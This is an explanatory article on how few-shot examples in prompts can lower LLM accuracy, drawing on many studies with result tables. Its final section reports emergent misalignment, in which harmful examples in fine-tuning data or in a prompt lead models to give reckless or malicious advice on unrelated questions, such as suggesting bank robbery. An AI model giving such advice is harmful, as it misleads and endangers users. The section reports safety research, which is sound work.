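This happened even though the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and the Qwen models ran in their thinking mode. However, the prompts included no warning that an example might be wrong, so a model could also have treated a strange example as a deliberate exception. A frontier reasoning model may well detect the inconsistent example, but Jiao, Wang and Hu tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

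### Two phases inside the model

To see where the reasoning goes wrong, they looked for the two competing rules inside the models. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activity at one layer, to detect whether a given operation occurred in the examples. When one example was corrupted, the probes detected both operations, most clearly in the early and middle layers.

They then used the logit lens, which converts the activity at an intermediate layer into the word the model would predict if it stopped there. They found that predictions formed only in the late layers. With four agreeing examples, the last layer shown in their illustration gave the correct operation a probability of 0.53 and the wrong one a probability of zero. With one corrupted example, those probabilities were 0.39 and 0.22.

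Jiao, Wang and Hu interpret this as two phases. The model first encodes both rules (conflict creation) and later has to select one (conflict resolution). The late-layer result seems the stronger evidence, because they trained the probes to detect an operation even if it occurred in only one example, so a positive reading may show little more than that the model processed the prompt.

They link each phase to a kind of attention head. Vulnerability heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attend much more to some positions in the list than to others, and their output changes a lot when the example in a favoured position is corrupted. They find these heads with a score that multiplies attention by sensitivity to corruption. Susceptible heads, mostly in the late layers, are those whose support for the correct rule over the wrong one drops most when a corrupted example appears.

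Masking a few of these heads improved accuracy on corrupted prompts by up to 11.1% for vulnerability heads and 10.3% for susceptible heads. These are relative gains, so 11.1% would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%. For Qwen3-4B, masking either kind of head improved accuracy by only 1% to 2%. Masking random heads made every model slightly worse, which suggests that the chosen heads contribute to the errors, but they account for only some of them.

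Masking is also an impractical fix for most developers because it requires access to the model's internals. It may not transfer well between tasks either. In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 20 susceptible heads but only 4 of their top 20 vulnerability heads.

### Correct examples that do harm

Checking every label would have prevented the errors above, but it would not catch correct examples that still mislead a model. Tong and colleagues describe a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, followed by a question about the USA. Both pairs are correct, but they fit "capital" and "largest city" equally well. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would show that the task is to name the largest city.

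Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested such harm systematically. They altered the inputs of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples, made sure that every label or answer was still correct, and then tested the models on ordinary inputs. They did this for three tasks:

- In sentiment analysis, they reversed the meaning of a review and updated its label. "This film is wonderful" might become "I can't say this film is wonderful", with the label "negative". Each prompt had 32 examples.
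- In logical reasoning, they added distracting facts and shuffled the premises, which left the answer unchanged. Each prompt had 8 examples.
- In maths word problems, they added irrelevant numbers, again without changing the answer. Each prompt had 16 examples.

For sentiment they also ran a control in which neutral statements, such as one about the sun rising in the east, replaced the reviews. If any disruption of the examples were enough to confuse a model, this should have done similar damage. These are some of the accuracies on ordinary reviews, with the last two columns showing the results when all 32 inputs had changed:

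| Model | No examples | Original examples | Altered examples | Irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

For the first four models, correct but altered examples were worse than either irrelevant sentences or no examples. The damage was usually much smaller when only some of the examples were altered. Llama-2-7B still scored 95.0% with half of them altered.

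Qiu and colleagues suggest that the altered reviews make reversing the sentiment look like part of the task. If a model gives more weight to "wonderful" than to "can't", the examples in effect pair positive words with negative labels, much as in the flipped-label experiments. The shop could cause the same problem if its only "other" examples were messages like "I don't want a refund, just a new bulb". The label would be correct, but the prompt would associate "refund" with "other".

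The largest recent models were almost unaffected. Reasoning can't explain this, because every model had to answer the sentiment questions with a single token. The test was very easy, so examples could lower scores a lot but barely raise them.

The logic problems left more room for examples to help. On the hardest set, altering all the examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below the 53.0% it got with no examples. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, but that was still 11 points better than its zero-shot score. On the harder maths problems, Llama-2-7B dropped from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13- and 70-billion versions didn't get worse. (These Llama-2 models date from 2023, and the maths test included no newer ones.)

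### Measuring whether an example helps

Since a correct example can be harmful, a developer needs some way to measure usefulness separately from correctness. Qiu and colleagues define the usefulness of example i as the error rate without it minus the error rate with it:

$$\Delta R_Q(D, i) = R_Q(D \setminus i) - R_Q(D)$$

Here D is the full set of examples, D \ i is the same set without example i, and R_Q is the error rate on inputs of type Q. Suppose the shop's prompt mislabels 12% of messages without a certain example and 15% with it. The example's usefulness is 12 − 15 = −3 percentage points, so the shop should remove it. A positive score would mean that the example reduces errors and is worth keeping.

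An example's usefulness depends on Q in the formula, because the same example can be harmful for ordinary messages and useful for messages that contain a negation. A developer who measures usefulness on the wrong mix of messages may delete an example that helps with real customers' messages.

This leave-one-out test is simple but takes many calls. With eight examples and 1,000 test messages, it needs 9,000, including the run with the full prompt. Noise can also look like an effect. On 200 messages, the three-point difference is only six errors. If adding the example turned nine right answers wrong and three wrong answers right, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in seven.

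If two examples share the same fault, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both can look harmless. It therefore helps to test removing suspicious examples in groups as well as one at a time. Removing an example also changes the balance and order of the labels, which may shift the answers for reasons unrelated to the example's content. It helps to also test a replacement with the same label in the same position, which keeps the balance and order unchanged.

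*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses a similar subtraction but replaces the error rate with a continuous score for how difficult a task is for the model. This score can detect an effect too small to change any answer, but computing it requires access to the model's probabilities.

### Fixing labels and choosing better examples

Checking labels is the obvious first fix for a short prompt, because a person can read eight examples in a minute. Its value is less clear for a large pool. Bodner found that auditing labels recovered only about one point on Jev in a test with few errors. With 10% of the labels wrong, using Jev's examples still scored 8.1 points higher than using no examples. An audit matters more when errors are frequent or skewed towards one label, and when the task follows rules that the model could not have learned elsewhere.

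If nobody can tell which label is right, it is better to delete the example. In Bodner's tests, deleting examples lowered scores by about 13 points less than mislabeling them did. Both remove some evidence, but a wrong label also adds evidence for the wrong answer.

Neither repair helps when the labels are correct and the inputs are unrepresentative. For that, the developer has to match the examples to the real inputs. Qiu and colleagues tested this by running the same prompts on altered reviews:

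| Model | No examples | Original examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.6% | 48.0% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 46.1% | 93.9% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 97.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.2% | 39.2% | 15.8% |

The ordinary examples lowered accuracy on these inputs, by more than half for Qwen2.5-32B. Matching examples raised that model's accuracy to 99.2%, but they made the smallest Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models worse, so matching isn't a guaranteed fix for weak models. The shop should take its examples from its inbox, including some awkward messages, instead of inventing tidy ones.

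A handful of fixed examples can't represent every kind of message, so many systems choose new ones for each input. The usual method turns texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and picks the examples closest to the input. On Jev, this added 6 to 11 points in pools with equal numbers of examples per label. Of six other models, four gained on new test items and one lost 14.5 points. Choosing similar examples also makes wrong labels more dangerous, because the model may copy the label of an example that closely matches the input.

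The examples closest to an input are not always the most useful. In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu (2026) found the 20 closest candidates for each input, used a decision model to estimate whether each candidate would help classify that input, and kept the best eight. Across five datasets, this scored on average 3.3 to 6.3 points higher than taking the eight closest. The models that used the examples had only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, so the gain may be smaller on stronger models.

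Choosing examples by similarity also fails when the text carries no familiar meaning. With opaque identifiers, such as random strings in place of names, it works no better than choosing at random, according to *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026). *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) criticizes similarity-based selection for ignoring what the model already knows, and proposes choosing examples by the topics they cover instead.

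Any method can pick only from the examples the shop has stored. When Bodner used one year's consumer complaints as examples for the next year's, the gain on Jev shrank to between zero and 2.6 points. The shop may therefore need new examples even if its stored ones matched last year's messages.

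## Why more examples, or full worked solutions, can lower accuracy

Even if the shop has corrected its labels and taken its examples from real messages, adding more examples or attaching a full worked solution to each one can lower accuracy. The size of the drop depends on the task, the length of the examples and how well the model reasons without them.

### From eight examples to hundreds

Many-shot prompts became practical once models could accept very long inputs. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues reported that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with many examples than with a few, including on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles.

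Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, repeated the comparison with newer models. With 100 or 150 examples instead of eight, GPT-4.1 gained more than one percentage point on eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks. It gained nothing on three academic benchmarks: MATH500 (competition maths), GSM8K and GPQA (difficult science questions). The Gemini version from the 2024 work was no longer available, so they ran a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same three benchmarks:

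| Prompt | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 86.3% | 94.5% | 57.1% |
| 400 examples (250 for GPQA) | 82.3% | 95.1% | 56.7% |
| Cheat sheet (explained below) | 88.0% | 94.5% | 60.4% |

The four-point loss on MATH500 is weak evidence by itself, because the test set had only 100 problems. But GPT-4.1 also did worse on these benchmarks when given hundreds of examples. It made more formatting errors too, so some of the loss may be unrelated to mathematics.

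Honda and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 had already learned the academic material, so extra examples gave it little new information. The BIG-Bench Hard tasks depend more on patterns specific to each dataset. By the same reasoning, many examples might help the model learn the shop's private rule about double charges, but would add little if "refund" has its ordinary meaning.

Small models can lose much more accuracy. In *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.1% on the language task QNLI with 8 examples, 78.0% with 256 and 66.7% with 1,024. With no examples it scored 20.3%, although guessing between QNLI's two possible answers would score about 50%. Part of the early gain therefore probably came from learning the answer format, as with the zero-shot MMLU scores discussed earlier.

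One proposed remedy is to choose the number of examples separately for each question. A program sorts the examples by relevance, adds them in batches and prompts the model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it is confident enough to answer the question. The program stops adding examples when the entropy of "yes" and "no" falls below a threshold. As described, this rule would also stop at a confident "no", which has low entropy too. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on QNLI to 82.5%, but Llama-3.2-3B reached only 51.2%, compared with 57.9% for a fixed set of 512 examples.

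### Good solutions in a long prompt

Worked solutions take up far more room than labels, so a prompt can become too long with only three of them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, had three small models solve training problems and kept the correct solutions. They then put three of these, chosen at random, in front of each MATH500 problem:

| Model | No examples | Three worked solutions |
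|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 67.7% | 77.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 87.5% | 68.1% |

Gemma's gain probably comes mostly from formatting. It often failed to put its final answer in the required box. When another language model extracted the answers, Gemma's score without examples rose from 67.7% to 91.1%.

Ministral's loss was real, and it grew much larger when Zhang and colleagues replaced the random solutions with solutions to problems similar to the test question. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5%. The new solutions came from harder problems and were longer, so the average prompt grew from 3,859 to 11,112 tokens. With one such solution instead of three, the prompt averaged 3,807 tokens and accuracy was 68.5%. This suggests that length was a cause, although the number of examples also changed.

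Ministral often solved one of the example problems instead of the one it was asked. With the long prompts, 64.3% of its answers matched the answer to one of the examples, compared with about 15% with the shorter prompts. A developer can look for this bug by comparing each output with the example answers in the prompt. Some matches will be coincidences, especially when answers are small whole numbers, but a jump from 15% to 64% is hard to explain by coincidence.

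To separate the effect of length from that of quality, Zhang and colleagues built what should be an ideal example for each problem. They had a model rewrite the problem so that the same solution process worked, then checked the new answer by majority vote. They discarded pairs with nearly identical wording or the same final answer, which left 318 pairs. Accuracy was higher with one such example than with an irrelevant example or none.

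Zhang and colleagues then made the prompts longer, either by repeating the ideal example or by adding unrelated ones. Accuracy rose at first but eventually fell below the score with no examples. Because accuracy fell even when the only example repeated was a good one, they conclude that length alone can cause the loss.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because repeating an example also repeats its answer, which by design was wrong for the test problem. A model that tends to copy from its prompt would be given the same wrong answer dozens of times. Padding the prompt with neutral text would have been a cleaner test of length. Either way, a developer can't assume that a prompt is safe because every example in it is good.

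### When more worked examples help

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models. On classification tasks, where the examples had no written reasoning, the ordinary models improved steadily as the number of examples grew. On reasoning tasks, where prompts included up to 128 examples with written reasoning, the ordinary models' accuracy became unstable and often fell. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 could lose accuracy.

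Reasoning models did better, with QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models generally improving on maths as the number of examples increased. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and its thinking became 24% shorter.

With thinking switched off, accuracy with the same 128 examples was only 65.8%. The paper interprets this as evidence that models need to think to learn from worked examples. The comparison can't establish that, because switching off thinking would probably lower accuracy even without examples.

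Developers usually pick the examples most similar to the test question. This helped on a banking classification task, but on geometry, number theory and detective stories it did worse than picking the least similar examples or ignoring similarity. Two maths problems can share most of their words and still need different methods.

The paper recommends examples that the model can easily follow, arranged so that the subject changes gradually. Its ordering method represents each example as a point in space and searches for a path through the points with few sharp turns. The method gained up to 5.42 percentage points on a maths task with 64 examples.

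### Replacing the examples with a cheat sheet

Honda and colleagues kept the information from many examples without the long prompt. They gave GPT-4.1 all the examples once and asked it to identify the most difficult ones and write a cheat sheet for them. From then on, each prompt contained only the cheat sheet, two examples to show the format, and the new question.

These are the averages over the eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks:

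| Prompt | Accuracy | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0% | 42,461 |
| Cheat sheet | 90.0% | 2,036 |

The cheat sheet kept about three quarters of the gain with a twentieth of the tokens. But Honda and colleagues chose these eight tasks because many examples helped on them, so the average overstates what a developer should expect on other tasks. They advise trying a small sample first, since nobody can reliably predict which tasks benefit.

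A cheat sheet is also easier to debug than 150 examples. In one task, the model had to say whom a pronoun referred to, or answer "ambiguous" if the sentence did not make this clear. The model kept guessing from common sense, for instance by assuming that a meeting with a director would be in the director's office. Honda and colleagues found a passage in the cheat sheet that encouraged this. After they removed it and told the model not to use world knowledge, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. The errors that prompted this edit probably came from the test questions, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

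Summaries can also lose useful information. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar method, in which a model extracts short lessons from earlier attempts. With three random lessons, Ministral scored 87.4% on MATH500, almost the same as with no examples and far higher than with full solutions. But Gemma scored 69.7% with lessons and 77.9% with full solutions, perhaps because the full solutions showed where to put the answer. Keeping two examples to show the format, as Honda and colleagues did, may avoid this problem.

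### Giving reasoning models someone else's reasoning

Early chain-of-thought examples contained a few sentences written by a person. Such examples might be too crude for a reasoning model, which can write far more detailed solutions by itself. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better examples would solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues took their examples from a collection of 114,000 problems with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, a program found the problems with the most similar wording and put them in the prompt with their full traces. The team tested five models on questions from AIME 2025, a high-school maths competition, and the hardest part of GPQA. Three of the models were from the Qwen3 family, and DeepSeek had trained the other two, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on R1's output.

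All five models did worse with examples than without, on both benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Loss with one example | Loss with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about 6 to 16 points | up to 35 points |
| GPQA | about 1 to 5 points | about 4 to 8 points |

An unfamiliar style can't explain these losses in the two models trained on R1's output, because they had learned from the same kind of traces. The 32-billion-parameter model also lost accuracy.

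Lack of space may explain some of the accuracy lost with three examples, though. For AIME, the average trace was 6,142 tokens long and the written answer added 751, so three examples take up about 20,700 tokens. Wang and colleagues capped the whole context at 32,000 tokens, which would leave roughly 11,000 for the model's own reasoning. A hard AIME problem can need more than that. One example usually leaves plenty of room, so the losses with one example are better evidence that the content itself lowers accuracy.

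These results seem to contradict *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, where reasoning models gained from more worked examples, but the experiments differed. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* used the much shorter solutions supplied with its datasets and did not select them by similarity in its main tests. Wang and colleagues used very long traces from the most similar problems, and *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* found that selecting examples by similarity harmed reasoning. A gain from 16 to 128 examples also does not show that either number is better than zero. Reasoning models can probably use short, varied solutions better than long solutions to similar problems, but nobody has tested all of these differences separately.

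### Copying a method and missing a method

Wang and colleagues describe two ways an example misleads the model. Sometimes the model treats a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copies steps that don't apply. At other times the example contains a useful method, but the model fails to extract it or applies it wrongly.

Wang and colleagues' main illustration of copying is less convincing than it looks. The example in the prompt asks for two four-digit numbers, made from the digits 1 to 8, that are as close together as possible. Its solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test question asks how many numbers use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues present this step as wrongly copied from the example.

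The conclusion that the model supposedly copied is correct. A number is divisible by 11 if the difference between the two sums is a multiple of 11. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require four digits that add up to 29, but the four largest add up to only 26. Both sums must therefore be 18, though the model still had to make sure that the last digit was even. Ministral's tendency to give the answer to an example is clearer evidence of copying.

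The failure to transfer a method is easier to see in a problem about 16 chairs in a row. The task is to count the sets of chairs that eight people could occupy if nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The example solved a different problem by listing every forbidden pair of neighbours. The same approach works for the chairs if the model lists forbidden groups of three, such as chairs 1, 2 and 3. Instead, the model skipped the list and worked as if no two people could sit side by side, which reduces the number of possible sets from 2,907 to 9.

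In another case, the example showed all three steps for calculating how far a particle travels before it decays. The model skipped the middle step, which corrects for the slowing of time at high speed, and got a distance that was too short.

These individual cases don't show how often each failure happens or whether the model would have made the same mistake without the example. The chairs error, for instance, could be an ordinary misreading. Running the same question several times with and without the example would help determine whether the example contributed to the error.

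### Insight-to-Solve

Wang and colleagues first tried a simple fix. The model wrote its reasoning with the example in the prompt, then a second call produced the answer from only the question and that reasoning. This was more accurate than an ordinary prompt with one example but less accurate than a prompt with none, which suggests that much of the harm came from the example making the reasoning worse.

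Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, also keeps the example's solution away from the model while it reasons about the new problem. In the notation used earlier, with x_ex for the example's question and z_ex for its reasoning trace, it has four steps:

1. The model compares the two questions without solving the new one. This gives a comparison c, drawn from p(c | x, x_ex).
2. It reads the example's reasoning and uses the comparison to extract methods that should carry over. This gives an analysis a, drawn from p(a | c, z_ex).
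3. It reasons about the new question with the help of the analysis but without the example's reasoning. This gives a new trace z, drawn from p(z | x, a).
4. It answers from the question and the new trace, following p(y | x, z).

For the chairs, the comparison might be that both problems restrict who can sit together, but one forbids pairs and the other groups of three. The analysis might then include a recommendation to list the forbidden groups before counting.

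An extended version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds of revision. In each round the model suggests corrections to its reasoning, reviews them and applies the best one. The table compares both versions on AIME 2025 with self-consistency over 3 and 32 attempts:

| Model | No examples | Insight-to-Solve | I2S+ | Most common of 3 | Most common of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 52.0% |
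| R1-distilled 14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 51.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 39.3% | 44.7% |

On AIME, Insight-to-Solve turned a loss into a gain of four to six points, but AIME has only 30 problems, so that is one or two more correct answers per run. On GPQA, the basic version gained at most two points and I2S+ gained 3.4 to 3.9.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the extra computation. On AIME, taking the most common of 32 answers did slightly better than I2S+, without examples, retrieval or special prompts. On GPQA, having the model criticise and revise its own solution beat basic Insight-to-Solve on all three models. I2S+ beat this self-revision method on both benchmarks, so the examples may well contribute something. Running the same steps with an irrelevant example would show how much the examples contribute.

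The method also helped two older OpenAI models. GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default, rose from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME, while the reasoning model o1-mini gained only 2.7 points. GPT-4.1 may have benefited mainly because the method made it reason in several stages, which o1-mini already did to some extent.

The steps appeal to developers mainly because they need no access to the model's internals. But each question takes several calls, and the input to one of them includes a trace of several thousand tokens. If the model already does well without examples, removing them fixes the problem and takes much less compute.

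### Examples that show only the answer

Short examples can do harm for a different reason. The shop's developer might ask for reasoning but leave it out of the examples:

```
Think step by step, then label the message "refund" or "other".

Message: I want a refund for this kettle.
Label: refund

Message: What time do you open on Sunday?
Label: other

Message: You charged me twice for one lamp. Please put this right.
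```

The instruction asks for reasoning, but both examples go straight from the message to the label. If the model follows the examples, it answers without writing the trace z, so the developer has accidentally turned off chain of thought.

This may explain a result in *DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 12 Southeast Asian languages. Several models did notably worse on maths and science with three examples than with none. The prompts without examples asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the examples showed only final answers. Han and colleagues suggest that the examples made the models more likely to answer directly. On reading comprehension and summarisation, where written reasoning probably matters less, three examples helped most models.

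Han and colleagues did not test this explanation. It could be tested by adding reasoning to the same examples to see whether accuracy recovers, and measuring how much the models write in each case. The explanation fits the 2022 results from Kojima and colleagues, where eight answer-only examples did far worse than a request to think step by step.

The effect may be weaker on models that reason in a separate phase before writing the visible answer. For these models, an answer-only example can illustrate the final output without implying that they should skip their reasoning.

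The developer can fix this by deleting the examples or adding the missing reasoning, which a model can help write. Honda and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each question with its correct answer and asked for an explanation, using only three human-written explanations as a guide. With the generated explanations included in the examples, GPT-4.1 scored noticeably higher on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks than it did with answer-only examples. Someone should still read a sample of the explanations, because a model that knows the answer can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't lead to it.

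*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss, but the cause is unclear. Fourteen models read commentary on an imaginary football shootout and had to name the winner. Some versions used strange rules, such as a point for every miss. With three correct question-answer pairs in the prompt, average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 81.8%. It fell by almost as much under the normal rules, so the strange rules weren't the main reason.

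The comparison was not entirely fair, because the prompts with examples were tested only on questions from the half that models had found harder, while the prompts without examples were tested on all the questions. If every error made without examples had been in the harder half, accuracy there would have been 89.2%, so the choice of questions can explain at most about 5 of the 13 points.

It also can't explain the drop in DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 100% without examples to an average of 92% with them. Albright and colleagues suspect that the models were unfamiliar with the prompt format. The paper doesn't specify whether the example answers included reasoning. If they didn't, they may have led the model to skip its own reasoning. The model may also have answered one of the example questions by mistake. Checking the wrong answers for missing reasoning and for matches with the examples would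 narrow down the cause.

### Advice from developers

Some developers of reasoning models responded to such losses by advising against older prompting methods. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek tested its reasoning models without examples and warned in 2025 that few-shot prompts could hurt their performance. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models recommended avoiding chain-of-thought prompts.

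A developer could follow OpenAI's recommendation by deleting "think step by step" and still keep a few examples of the desired output, but following DeepSeek's would mean removing the examples too. That may be too strict in some cases, since *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* found that R1 itself improved on maths as the number of worked examples grew. The advice also dates from 2025 and may not suit newer models.

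The safest approach is to include a prompt with no examples in every comparison. The leave-one-out test from the previous section doesn't do this, because it compares a prompt with eight examples to prompts with seven. All of those prompts could score within a point of each other and still score ten points below a plain instruction.

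## How bad examples can change behaviour on unrelated questions

The wrong labels and misleading solutions described so far cause errors on the task the examples show. Examples of harmful behaviour can also change how a model answers unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions that were not about code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

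Researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o linked to toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. According to this explanation, a model learns many characters from its training text, and fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour strengthens a malicious one.

Afonin and colleagues (2026) showed that harmful examples in a prompt can change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions without any change to its weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Afonin's group explains this effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and that instructions to prioritise the context made it worse.

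The shop's refund labels are unlikely to cause this, because they contain nothing harmful. The risk is greater if the shop also has the model write replies and uses old chats as examples, including some in which an employee talked customers into expensive loans. The shop would probably test the new prompt only on messages about orders, so it might not notice if the model started giving reckless advice about an overheating kettle.

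### Examples as evidence for a character

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe how a few examples could bring out a character that a model rarely shows. They treat each example as evidence about which character should answer. If c is the character, c′ is its absence and D is the set of examples, then:

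$$\log\frac{p(c \mid D)}{p(c' \mid D)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(D \mid c)}{p(D \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is how likely the reckless character was before the examples, and the second is how much more likely the examples are with that character than without it. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 and each example is four times as likely to come from the reckless character. Three examples raise its probability to 6%, five to 51% and seven to 94%, so a prompt can seem safe until the developer adds two more examples. In practice, later examples provide somewhat less evidence than earlier ones.

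Bigelow and colleagues fitted a version of this formula to Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples, and its predictions for held-out settings correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. But they tested only small models, and nearly all their questions were about the same character as the examples. Their experiments explain how examples can make a model adopt a character, but don't show that this affects its answers on unrelated subjects.

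### The same advice as examples and as documents

A few-shot prompt with harmful answers exposes the model to harmful text and also sets up a pattern for it to continue. Liu and colleagues separated these two factors by keeping the text the same and changing how it was presented.

Each prompt contained eight reckless answers, about either risky investments or extreme sports. One type of prompt showed each answer after its original question, as the assistant's own reply, and ended with a space for the next reply. The other type presented the same answers word for word as document excerpts to consult, without the original questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, answered 64 other questions with each type of prompt, using ten separate sets of eight answers per subject. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the 640 outputs for each combination of prompt type and subject, and counted an output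 as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

| Subject of the harmful answers | Shown as examples | Shown as documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points |

All ten sets produced a gap of between 11 and 44 points for both subjects. A developer who tried only one set could badly misjudge the risk.

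On the 35 of the 64 questions that had no connection to money, health or physical danger, the examples led to 28.6% misaligned answers for finance and 31.4% for sports, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% for the documents. Reckless answers to the other questions might be spillover from a similar subject. When a person who felt isolated after moving abroad asked for advice, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home if the prompt contained the examples, but suggested learning a few basic phrases and building up from there if it contained the documents.

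People also graded 320 of the outputs without knowing which prompt produced each one. They found rates of 31.3% and 0% for finance and 26.3% and 1.3% for sports, so the gap doesn't depend on the automatic judge.

### An invitation to continue

The two prompts differ in several ways, since the documents came with a header and without questions. To find out which difference matters, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial advice in eight ways:

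| Presentation | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Examples, with a space for the next answer | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without the header | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of the assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
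| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout produced almost no misaligned answers when a label marked the advice as bad or as someone else's, so the layout is harmless by itself. The header made no difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on whether the prompt presents the text as behaviour for the model to continue.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results in the last two rows are what one would expect from ordinary instruction-following, since those prompts asked the model to keep the attitude and decision rule of reckless advice. The first row matters more to developers because a few-shot prompt contains no such explicit request, yet the model behaved much as if it did.

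The content has to be harmful as well. The same request produced no misaligned answers when combined with safe advice of equal length, but 54.3% of answers were misaligned when it was combined with harmful advice.

A fine-tuning experiment points in a similar direction. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained open models on web documents about subjects such as villains and domination. Even after a program had cleaned up the documents and added a matching question to each, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and the model with that rate gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Training on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same documents led to up to 10.8% misaligned answers and far fewer incoherent ones. This resembles the gap between examples and documents, but the experiment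 didn't rule out that something about machine-written text caused the difference.

### How Grok differed from Gemini

Chat systems keep a record of who wrote what, so harmful text can arrive as the assistant's own earlier turns or as the output of a tool, such as a search. Liu and colleagues tried both, with and without a request to continue in the same way. These are the rates of misaligned answers:

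| Model and subject | Assistant's turns | Assistant's turns, with request | Tool output | Tool output, with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the request almost equally often for its own turns and for tool output. Grok, a model from xAI, followed it for its own turns but almost never for tool output. The difference was large but narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A harness that pastes tool results and earlier replies into one block of text would remove the distinction that seems to protect Grok.

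Without the request, harmful answers in Gemini's real chat history caused little misalignment on a new set of 35 questions, taken from a collection meant to bring out particular character traits. Examples written as plain text produced misaligned answers to the same questions 53% to 68% of the time. These results come from two experiments that may differ in other ways, but they give developers a reason to test examples in both forms.

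### Which other models are affected

With the original pair of prompts, Grok's gap was 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 points for a set of false beliefs. Kimi K2.5's gap was almost zero for finance and 6.2 points for the false beliefs.

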